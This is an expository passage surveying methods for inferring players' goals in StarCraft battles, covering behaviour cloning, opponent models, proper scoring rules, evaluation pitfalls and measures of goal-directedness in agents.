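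Behaviour cloning produced the first stage of AlphaStar, but it also works on a much smaller scale. In *Bayesian Networks for Micromanagement Decision Imitation in the RTS Game Starcraft*, Parra and Garrido imitated one person controlling two Dragoons against three Hydralisks in Brood War. The person played 30 fights on a purpose-built map, and recording the situation every five frames gave over 8,000 examples.

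The model is a Bayesian network, which links each variable to the few others that affect it and stores a table of probabilities for each link. The player helped design it. A Dragoon's next action depends on its hit points, the other Dragoon's hit points, whether an enemy is targeting it, and the distance to its current target. Other parts of the network predict the action's direction and distance.

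When the network controlled the Dragoons, it won 44.5% of 200 fights, while the game's built-in AI won none. The network's top choice matched the player's in 80% of 50 situations. The player's choices came from the training fights, so this figure doesn't show how well the network would predict the same person's choices in new fights.

The software always took the most probable action, which removes some of the evidence about goals. When a damaged Dragoon was under attack and its target was very close, the player attacked 67% of the time, guarded 22% and moved 11%, but the software attacked every time. If the player moved to save the Dragoon, those rare moves would be the best evidence of the player's goal. A researcher should therefore keep the probabilities of all the actions.

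Researchers can also use cloning to infer goals by training a separate clone for each one. Suppose skilled players fight under secret instructions to either "escape" or "destroy". The clone trained on the "escape" fights chooses to retreat with loaded weapons in 70% of decisions, and the clone trained on the "destroy" fights does so in 10%. If the marines in a new battle retreat when they could have fired, the odds of "escape" over "destroy" increase sevenfold. This method applies Bayes' rule as inverse planning does, but takes the probabilities from human play instead of a reward and a forward model. It doesn't assume that players are rational, but it requires labelled fights for every goal.

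### Finding common sequences

Pattern mining looks for sequences of actions that recur across many replays. *Sequential Pattern Mining in StarCraft* (Leece and Jhala, 2021) applies the Generalized Sequential Pattern algorithm to Brood War. The algorithm counts how many records contain each action, discards the rare actions, combines the rest into longer sequences and counts again. A sequence can't be more common than its parts, so the algorithm can skip most possible combinations.

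In a set of 1,000 battles, a pattern-mining algorithm might find "move back, attack, move back, attack" in 300, and so discover kiting without anyone defining it. Leece and Jhala found common patterns in both small-scale and large-scale actions, and checked that the patterns corresponded to how people understand expert play. They left the task of learning goals from these patterns to future work.

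Mining replays for common command sequences could turn a stream of commands into a list of manoeuvres, which is a more convenient input for a model of goals. Researchers would need to merge repeated clicks first, or these would dominate the results. They could also infer little about a sequence's purpose from how common it is, because kiting zealots looks the same whether the player wants to kill them or delay them. It would be more useful to compare how common each sequence is in fights with different known goals.

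### Inferring a strategy from limited scouting

In *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012), Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues tried to infer, from what scouts saw, what a Brood War opponent was building. They used 509 games between Protoss and Terran players and took the Terran player's point of view.

In their model, the Protoss player is always in one of 30 hidden states and can change state every 30 seconds. Each state has its own probabilities of producing each type of unit. For a given type, the probability of producing *k* units is

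P(0) = 1 − ν, and P(*k*) = ν × Poisson(*k* − 1; λ) for *k* > 0.

Here ν is the probability of producing any, and λ is the average number produced beyond the first. The states have no names, and training finds the ones that best explain production in the replays.

A second part of the model estimates how likely a scout is to see a unit that exists, based on how much of the Protoss player's main base and likely second base the scout has seen. Not seeing a unit can then count as evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose there is an even chance that the opponent has a certain building. If the scout had a 37% chance of seeing it but didn't, the probability that it exists falls to 39%. If the scout had a 90% chance of seeing it but didn't, the probability falls to 9%.

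Once scouting began, the model generally estimated the numbers of Zealots and Dragoons better than averages from other games did. The averages were usually better for workers, which nearly all players build at a similar rate.

In one game, the Protoss player was preparing to fly a Reaver, a powerful ground unit, behind enemy lines to attack workers. About three minutes in, the Terran scout saw a Robotics Facility, and the model favoured an Observatory, the standard next building. Two minutes later, the scout saw a Robotics Support Bay, which players build only to make Reavers. The model's probability of a Reaver rose considerably before the player had built one. The forecast was good, but the researchers chose this game partly because its scouting was unusually effective. They also supplied the knowledge that players use Reavers to kill workers, since the model predicted only the unit.

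A version for battles would need states that can change several times a second, with steps and shots as its outputs. Some of these states would probably represent moments such as "reloading" or "chasing" rather than the player's goal in the fight.

### A British defence project

In *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues used StarCraft II to study military decision-making for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They built one model to locate enemies in the fog of war and another to classify the opponent's strategy.

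The first model takes maps of what a player can see and estimates where every enemy unit is. The researchers used 79,806 ladder games between Terran players. They measured the overlap between the squares where the model placed hidden units and the squares that contained them, with 1 as a perfect score. The model scored 0.42, and the best simple rule scored 0.26. It located bases well but had limited success with concentrations of mobile units. The researchers also couldn't get it to learn anything useful from earlier moments in the game. These weaknesses are serious in battles, because an army hidden nearby can change what a retreat means.

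For the second model, an algorithm sorted 8,768 games into seven groups. The researchers watched samples and then named the groups, which include "air", "turtle" (heavy defence) and "all-in" (an early attack with little investment in the economy). A neural network then learned to predict the group from the opponent's units, buildings and spending.

Its accuracy was 30% in the first two minutes and 81% after ten. The largest group contains about a quarter of the games, so the early result is only slightly better than always guessing that group. The later result is higher partly because the researchers' labels describe how whole games went, and after ten minutes much of that has already happened. If a player plans to build an air force but loses too many workers to do it, the label will describe what they built instead.

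These results also used the opponent's true units and buildings, which a player can't see. When the researchers instead gave a simpler version of the classifier the first model's estimates, it labelled every game "all-in". Its average F1 score across the seven strategies, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.49 to 0.015. Adjusting the estimates to look more like real data raised the score only to 0.065.

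The classifier was never trained on estimated inputs, and Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues expect that retraining on them would help. A model that predicts goals in battle could fail in the same way if researchers trained it on full replays and then gave it only one player's view.

### ROA-Star

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues trained their model on the limited view from the start. Their program, ROA-Star, adds an opponent model to AlphaStar's training method. They trained the opponent model on 120,938 ladder games between Protoss players.

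One part of the model turns the enemy units, buildings and technologies seen so far into a numerical summary. Another part uses this to predict how many units of each type the opponent has, which technologies they are researching, and whether they have placed important buildings outside their base. On 3,000 test games, the model achieved a mean average precision of 0.73 for technologies and 0.75 for building locations. Average precision is close to 1 when a model ranks nearly all true cases above false ones.

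A production building near the enemy's base often signals an early attack, so predicting its location comes close to describing an intention. But the model outputs only the location, and a person has to infer the reason for it.

ROA-Star also learns to scout. Every 30 seconds, it receives a reward for any reduction in the error of its predictions:

*r* = max(*H*(*t*) − *H*ₘᵢₙ, 0),

where *H*(*t*) is the error at the start of the period and *H*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest error during the next 30 seconds. Sending a scout to a place that reveals the opponent's strategy therefore earns a reward. A similar measure could show which moments in a battle are most informative about a player's goal.

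Adding both the summary and the scouting reward raised the program's win rate from 22% to 52% against an opponent using a particular Stalker strategy, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others. The full system won 32 of 60 games against three professionals. Its predictions clearly help it play well, but a program can respond to an opponent's army without representing what the opponent wants.

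Huang and colleagues also plotted the summaries for four opponents with different fixed strategies. After 30 seconds the summaries were indistinguishable, after three minutes they overlapped, and after six minutes they formed separate groups.

### A summary of the player

Two players may act differently in the same situation, and a model that averages over them may predict neither well. Paleja and Gombolay (2019), in *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, addressed this by giving each StarCraft II player an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learns. The network takes the game state and the player's embedding and outputs a probability for each of 40 action types.

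During training, each prediction error adjusts both the network and the player's embedding. For a new player, the network stays fixed and only the embedding changes after each observed action. Compared with an ordinary network, adding the embedding reduced the prediction error by almost 10%, while adding a memory of earlier moments without the embedding reduced it by about 1%.

A version that learned by comparing the chosen action with each alternative had about a third of the ordinary network's error. This figure may not be comparable with the others, because choosing between two actions is easier than choosing among 40.

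An embedding could reflect caution, slow input or a favourite hotkey as easily as a goal. Paleja and Gombolay tested whether the embedding would help a second network estimate how well a player would do in a game, but that network did worse than one without it. The embedding improved performance on the task it was learned from, but was not a general description of the player.

They chose to predict actions rather than goals because methods that infer goals typically need a list of goals or possible rewards in advance. Their model doesn't need such a list, but it only forecasts actions.

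### Departures from typical play

TRACE, which Zhang and Yang, in *Tracing strategic divergence*, published in January 2026, compares professional StarCraft II games with typical ones. It uses tournament games from SC2EGSet and records about 55 features every second, including workers, upgrades and the numbers of important units. A neural network learns typical paths for each pairing of races. The deviation of a feature is

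|Δ| = |*x* − *p*| / σ,

where *x* is its value in the game, *p* is its value on the typical path and σ is its standard deviation. If a player has 14 Stalkers when 20 would be typical, and σ is 4, the deviation is 1.5. TRACE reduces an army's position to the centre of its main group, so it can't represent the control of individual units.

In 60 test games, the first significant deviation came 8.4% of the way through on average. In a ten-minute game, that is about 50 seconds in, before either player has much of an army. Some of these deviations may be small differences in timing rather than strategic choices.

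TRACE also uses templates to explain the deviations in words. When the largest deviation is in technology, for example, the explanation is that the player failed to commit to the standard timing. A player who delayed technology on purpose to attack early would get the same explanation. Twelve experienced players rated the reports an average of 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.3 for causal coherence, but these ratings don't show that the explanations match the analyzed players' reasons.

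Zhang and Yang also report that their alternative versions of the games were 91% closer to the typical path. Their appendix explains that each alternative is a weighted average of the real game and the typical path:

alternative = (1 − α) × real game + α × typical path.

Setting α to 0.91 reduces the distance by 91% whatever happened in the game, so the reduction doesn't show that the player could have played the alternative or would have wanted to.

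### Asking a video model

A video-language model can describe a goal in words without choosing from a fixed list. The question about Zest and Reynor's intentions comes from *Scaling RL to Long Videos*, which presents one such model, LongVILA-R1. The paper's benchmark has four types of question, including "goal and purpose", and the model averaged 72.0% across all four. The benchmark covers many kinds of video, so this average doesn't measure how well the model understands StarCraft II.

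To make the training data, one model captioned clips of about ten seconds, and a language model used the captions to write questions, reasoning and answers. A single caption might describe a seven-second fight only as two armies clashing, and an answer based on it could hardly depend on whether the marines turned to shoot as soon as they had reloaded.

Current models are much stronger than LongVILA-R1, which dates from 2025. Researchers could also give them better input for battles by using the positions, health and cooldowns from the replay instead of a video.

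### Separate beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to output goals directly. They tested it on simulated pedestrians, not on StarCraft. Each pedestrian walked to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class, and had preferences and could wrongly believe some destinations were closed.

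The model takes as input ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the current walk so far. It first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and which destinations they believe are open, then uses these estimates and the current path to predict the destination. The simulator supplied the correct preferences, beliefs and goals for training. Professional replays cannot provide these labels.

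Because the estimates are separate, researchers can change one and see how the prediction responds. Replacing the estimated preferences with a preference for another type of place raised the probability of that type by about 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Changing the beliefs had much less effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones, and removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy by less than one point.

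This would be a problem in StarCraft II, where the right move can depend on what a player believes. The player who retreated from two zealots because four others might be nearby would look much like a player who only wanted to save the marines.

### Comparison with inverse planning

Doering and colleagues also compared their model with inverse planning. The table shows how often each method identified the destination of new pedestrians whose combinations of false beliefs were also new:

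| Share of the path seen | Learned model | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 38% | 40% |
| 75% | 52% | 58% |
| 100% | 56% | 94% |

Inverse planning had a major advantage because the researchers gave it a nearly correct rule for how the pedestrians moved. The gap at 100% is also partly due to the learned model averaging over the whole path, which gives the final position little influence even though it is the destination. For familiar pedestrians, the learned model was slightly better when it had seen between 40% and 60% of the path.

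Nobody has an equally accurate rule for how StarCraft II players act. A small error in the rule, such as leaving out reloading, can reverse an inverse planner's answer. A model trained on replays can learn the effects of reloading, collisions and human mistakes, which gives it an advantage in battles similar to those in its training data.

Learned models also benefit from the large number of replays, but mainly for forecasting, because every replay contains orders to predict while labelled goals are scarce. A sensible compromise is to train a network first on orders from many games, then on a few thousand fights with known goals.

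Inverse planning should adapt better to new situations. When a patch increases the Ghost's range, a researcher can change that number in the forward model and recalculate which actions make sense. A learned model may need new replays, or at least training data with varied ranges. Doering and colleagues' test doesn't settle this, because its new pedestrians walked around the same map and followed the same rules as the old ones.

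A classifier also learns how common each goal was in its training data. Suppose 90% of the training battles have the goal "destroy" and 10% have "delay", and the model gives "destroy" a probability of 80% in a new battle. The odds have fallen from 9:1 to 4:1, so the movements are evidence for "delay". In a set of battles where the two goals are equally common, the same movements should mean only a 31% probability of "destroy". Researchers can make this correction if they know how common the goals are in both sets, and if players pursue each goal the same way in both.

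Goals are easier to read in inverse planning because the researcher defines each one before the calculation starts. A learned model can infer the same goals if it has labels for them. Using clones as the control rule would combine explicit goals with behaviour learned from people. For battles unlike those in the training data, the researcher would still need a forward model to work out what each goal requires.

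## Judging whether a model has found the goal

A predicted goal counts as right if it matches the answer from one of the sources discussed earlier, such as secret instructions or experienced players' judgements. A model can be right in most test battles just by learning which goals are common or how certain players like to move. Researchers should therefore measure how well it predicts in matches it hasn't seen, then change the situation to check whether the inferred goal still explains what the player does.

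### Accuracy during the battle

A correct answer is more useful early in a fight than at the end, so researchers should measure accuracy at several points. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) does this by calculating accuracy for different fractions of the observations:

Acc(λ) = share of battles in which the model's top goal is right after it has seen a fraction λ of the battle.

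If several goals tie for first place, the model has to pick one at random. This rule is stricter than the one Gusmão and colleagues used, which counts an answer as correct if it includes the true goal.

Reporting accuracy at fractions of a battle's length can mislead when battles differ in length. A quarter of a seven-second skirmish is under two seconds, while a quarter of a one-minute siege is fifteen. An opponent in a live match also doesn't know how long the fight will last. Researchers should also report accuracy after one, two and five seconds, and compare the same battles at each time, because short ones can end before the later measurements.

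### The log score

Unlike accuracy, the log score distinguishes a 51% guess from a 99% guess. It is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true goal, and lower scores are better. With four possible goals, a model that gives the true one a probability of 0.7 scores −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, while a uniform guess scores −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39.

Researchers average the log score over all test battles. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes this score as strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its real beliefs. Suppose the marines' goal is to escape in 70% of fights that look a certain way and to destroy the enemy in the rest. A model that gives "escape" a probability of 0.7 in these fights will average 0.61. If it gives 0.9 instead, it will average 0.76, which is worse because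 a lower score is better.

A model that gives the true goal a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty, so a single mislabelled battle could make its average penalty infinite. To avoid this, a model should give every goal on the list at least a small probability.

The Brier score is also strictly proper. With two possible goals, it is the square of one minus the probability given to the true goal. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose a cautious model gives the true goal 0.65 in each of ten battles, and a bold one gives it 0.95 in nine battles and 0.01 in the tenth. The cautious model has the better log score (0.43 against 0.51), but the bold model has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.12). *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score, partly because it can be read directly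 as bits of information. Raising the probability of the true goal from 0.25 to 0.7 improves the log score by about 1.5 bits.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often each goal occurs. If it gives "escape" a probability of about 70% in each of 200 battles, the players should have wanted to escape in about 140 of them. A model that ignores the movements and always reports how common each goal is would also be calibrated, so calibration isn't enough by itself. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) describes the usual aim as making predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

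Researchers should check calibration separately for early and late moments. A model might assign too high a probability to marines fleeing when they first step back, and too low a probability after they have passed up several safe shots. These errors could cancel out in an overall check.

### Predicting later actions

In most professional battles, nobody knows the true goal, but researchers can test whether an inferred goal helps predict what the player does next. They stop the record halfway through, let the model infer the goal, and score the probabilities it gives to the player's actions over the next two seconds.

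Researchers should then repeat the test using a goal inferred from a different battle with similar armies. If that goal works just as well, the one inferred from the original battle adds nothing.

### Baselines

A score means little without simpler methods to compare it with. A baseline that always guesses the most common goal is the comparison for the model's inferred goals, and the other baselines are the comparison for its predictions of targets, movements and orders.

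| Baseline | What it predicts | What it would mean if the model did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest goal | Each goal's share of the training battles | The model learned nothing useful from the movements |
| Nearest target | Units attack the closest enemy or go to the closest destination | Positions alone are enough |
| Continued motion | Units keep their present direction and speed | The model only extends the path |
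| Automatic behaviour | What the engine makes units do without new commands | The model predicts the game's rules and not the player's choices |
| Cloned policy without goals | What players usually do in that situation | Adding goals doesn't improve on habit |

A baseline that assigns each goal a probability equal to its share of the battles can be much harder to beat than a uniform guess. If 94% of the battles have the goal "destroy" and three other goals have 2% each, this baseline has an average log loss of 0.29. It beats a model that gives the true goal a probability of 0.7 every time, which has a log loss of 0.36.

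The clone is the most important comparison for predicting actions. It should have the same training data, inputs and network size as the model, so that the goals are the only difference.

### Keeping the test separate from the training data

Researchers should assign whole matches to either training or testing. Uriarte and Ontañón evaluated their learned parameters by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after learning from the other nine. Their method often splits one fight into several battle records, so dividing those records at random would put parts of many fights in both the training and test data.

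Holding out players is harder because every match has two. Suppose a researcher holds out a fifth of the players in the 190 professional games in the Esports World Model Dataset, and all players meet equally often. Only about 8 games would be between two held-out players, and about 61 would pair a held-out player with one seen in training. The researcher could use the mixed games to test the model only on the held-out player's goals, or repeat the test with different groups of held-out players.

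Researchers should also test the model on new maps and new patches, preferably changing only one at a time. If the score falls on new maps but not on new patches, the model has probably memorised locations.

The test data can also contain the answer. A model that takes the opponent's place shouldn't receive the player's orders, queued commands, resources or camera position, all of which Ma and colleagues record. It should also not receive:

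- units hidden by the fog of war, or the current state of a building that the opponent only remembers
- later losses, the reason the battle ended or its total length
- players' names, which could reveal a player's favourite manoeuvre.

*Scouting By Reward* (2026) tested whether models could recognise the styles of five professional players of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. To remove other clues to who was playing, the researchers took 150 new clips, muted them, and removed the nicknames, on-screen interface, radar and list of kills. They couldn't fully hide the decorative designs on weapons and gloves, which might still have identified a player.

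### Why 140,797 battles are fewer than they seem

Battles from the same match have the same players, map and strategy, and often the same surviving units. If a model misreads one player's habits, it will probably make the same mistake several times in that match. Battles from one match therefore provide less information than the same number from separate matches.

Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain how to correct for this in studies of students taught in groups. In their formula, *m* is the number of students in a group, and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are all the same. For *n* battles with *m* in each match, the effective sample size is

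*n* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)).

For Uriarte and Ontañón's 140,797 battles from 600 games, *m* is about 235. If we assume ρ is 0.05, the denominator is 12.7 and the effective sample is about 11,100 battles. For a model that is right in 70% of the battles, the margin of error would then be 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.2.

The true ρ could be quite different. The effective sample would be about 42,000 if ρ were 0.01 and about 2,950 if it were 0.2. Researchers can estimate ρ from how the model's errors cluster within matches. The formula also assumes that every match has the same number of battles. A simple alternative to the formula is to draw 600 matches at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this many times to see how much the score varies.

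Adding matches helps much more than adding battles from the same matches. If the correlation between battles in the same match (ρ) is 0.05, even an unlimited number of battles from one match would provide only as much information as 20 independent battles. The effective sample is even smaller if the same players appear in many matches.

### A goal or a habit

A model could pass all these tests without identifying a goal. Suppose a player's marines always retreat up the same ramp and into a bunker. The player may want them to reach the bunker, or may just be sending them back the way they came. Both explanations predict the same movements in every recorded fight.

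More replays of the same kind won't separate explanations that fit the existing ones equally well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, an AI chooses between two medical treatments and knows exactly how well each works. An observer sees the choices and results, and knows what the AI is trying to maximise. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. The observer still can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer for these patients, because two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier results. On a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1, the AI could believe that the second treatment is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first.

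Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out some choices. The observer is more likely to be able to do so if the new condition was already common in the data. For example, if the ramp happened to be blocked in many recorded fights, those fights would help an observer predict what the player will do when someone blocks it on purpose.

### Tests by changing the conditions

With simulated agents, researchers can return to the same position, change one thing and run the fight again. Each explanation of the retreat predicts a different set of responses:

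| Change | The goal is to reach the bunker | The goal is to delay until help arrives | The marines habitually go back the way they came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the ramp | They take another route to the bunker | They stay out of reach, wherever there is room | They walk to the blocked ramp |
| Move the bunker | They head for its new position | They retreat as before | They retreat as before |
| Bring reinforcements early | They continue to the bunker | They turn and fight | They continue up the ramp |

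Researchers should fix the inferred goal and write down its predictions before running the changed fights, so that they can't choose a new goal afterwards to fit the results. They can then compare the log scores of the goal-based model and the clone. If the goal-based model gave the detour a probability of 0.8 and the clone gave it 0.1, each detour would favour the goal-based model by 8 to 1. The changes should also be new to the clone, because one that has seen many blocked ramps may have learned to go round them.

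An agent may fail to adapt even if it has the goal, because it hasn't seen that the ramp is blocked or can't find another route. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) separates ability from goal-directedness, which it defines as how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. In StarCraft II, researchers could first order the agent to reach the bunker by the other route. If it can't, its failure to take a detour is weak evidence about its goal.

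In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model GPT-OSS-20B could reach a goal square on a grid. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, which suggests that it wasn't just following a habit such as moving up and to the right.

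The researchers also found behaviour that the goal didn't explain. In one set of grids, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. An observer who saw only the runs with a door couldn't have known that the key attracted the agent even when it was useless.

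Researchers can't rerun a professional match with the same player and a blocked ramp, but they can look for natural comparisons. Competitive StarCraft II maps are usually symmetrical, and the same player sometimes fights on one side and sometimes on the other, so a model of the player's goals should work equally well on both. Other comparisons are less reliable. A player who has blocked their own ramp probably planned a different defence from the start, so any difference in the retreat may come from that plan rather than from the blocked ramp.

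### Do StarCraft agents anticipate danger or only react?

Amos-Binks and Weber (2023), in *Risk Management*, used natural comparisons to study 13 artificial players of Brood War across 11,695 replays from a 2020 tournament. Some units can fly and others can cloak, or turn invisible, and a player needs particular units to deal with each threat. The researchers asked whether the artificial players built these defences in response to a threat they had seen, in anticipation of one, or on a fixed schedule.

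The researchers recorded the value of each agent's defences every 30 seconds and used difference-in-differences to estimate the agent's reaction. In their illustration, an agent has three anti-aircraft units before it sees enemy aircraft and five afterwards. In a comparable game without a sighting, the number stays at one. The estimated reaction is (5 − 3) − (1 − 1) = 2 units. The full analysis also adjusts for each agent's usual defences at that time and for the value of everything it owns.

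On average, defences increased significantly after agents first saw either threat. A causal forest, which compares similar situations with and without a sighting, also showed significant reactions. The two methods gave considerably different estimates of how strongly agents reacted to aircraft, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The evidence of anticipation is weaker. The difference-in-differences analysis showed significantly higher defences in the 30 seconds before the first sighting, but the causal forest gave no usable estimate because threats tended to appear at almost the same time in every game. The early increase might also occur because the agent keeps a separate building schedule for each opponent, which adjusting for its average schedule wouldn't fully remove.

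One result had support from outside the replays. The analysis found that an agent called McRave hardly reacted to aircraft until very late in the game. Its programmer confirmed that the 2020 version didn't build anti-aircraft defences early on but could add suitable units later.

The study concerns production over whole games, but researchers could use the same design for battles. They could compare how marines move before and after siege tanks come into view with how marines move in similar fights without tanks. If the marines slow down only after the tanks appear, the player is probably reacting to them. If the marines slow down earlier, the player may have expected tanks, but researchers would need to check whether a scout had already seen them.

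### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers can also measure how well a goal explains behaviour as a whole. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps us to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works in three steps:

1. Use a softmax rule to predict the actions of an agent with the proposed goal.
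2. Choose the value of β, the rule's reliability setting, that predicts the observed actions best.
3. Subtract the average log score of these predictions from the log score of a uniform guess.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8 and has an average log loss of 0.50. A uniform guess has a log loss of 0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

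Because the method fits β, doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. Marines that always walk into danger could likewise score high for survival, so researchers should check the sign of β before concluding that marines are trying to survive.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal region in a small grid and then made the region larger. The agents' goal-directedness score for the true reward fell because more ways of moving now succeeded. When the method could search for a reward that fitted better, the score stayed high because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the region. Similarly, if no enemy can catch a player's marines, their survival is little evidence that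 the player was trying to save them.

An agent's MEG score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any perfectly predictable agent gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making exactly the moves it makes. To avoid this, researchers should define battle goals by results, such as surviving marines or dead zealots, rather than by movements such as stepping back.

The measure also can't be calculated from recordings alone, because the researcher has to simulate other ways of playing to see what they would achieve. The StarCraft II engine makes this possible, but the researcher must decide how the opponent would have responded. Even a high score may reflect a habit that happens to serve the goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions might distinguish such a habit from pursuit of the goal.

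### Does the goal depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. Its most serious objection is that the same behaviour fits goals at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The goal of marines holding a ramp may be to hold it for twenty seconds, until a base is finished, or for as long as they can. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure describes how well a researcher's model fits an agent, and that several interpretations can be equally valid.

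MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. If two mice are competing for cheese, one that walks away might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to work out which. Calculating what each mouse should do soon becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. This limitation applies directly to StarCraft II, where feints are common.

Another example from MacDermott and colleagues is less convincing. They argue that when there is no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. MEG gives a score of 0 here, which they would interpret as a lack of evidence for a goal, and they warn that this doesn't prove there is no goal.

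Looking inside an agent may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify the task from a network's weights. The programs did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for it to have a recognisable form.

Arghal and colleagues, who cite this criticism, had more success by studying the activity inside a single language model while it worked. From this activity, they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. The two results are compatible, because comparing the weights of many separate networks is much harder than interpreting one network's activity during a task. The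 method could help check the goals of artificial StarCraft II players, but it can't be used on human professionals.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies more modestly that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit. Researchers have to state which goals they compared, and others can test alternatives. The paper accepts that a good fit doesn't prove that a particular goal is the agent's own. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

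Their argument is a good reason not to treat any one description of a goal as the only correct one. Some descriptions are still better than others, because many predict different behaviour when the conditions change. A player under secret instructions also has an assigned goal that doesn't depend on what an observer thinks. If "hold the ramp" and "protect the base behind it" predict the same behaviour in every situation the researchers can test, the researchers should report them as one answer.
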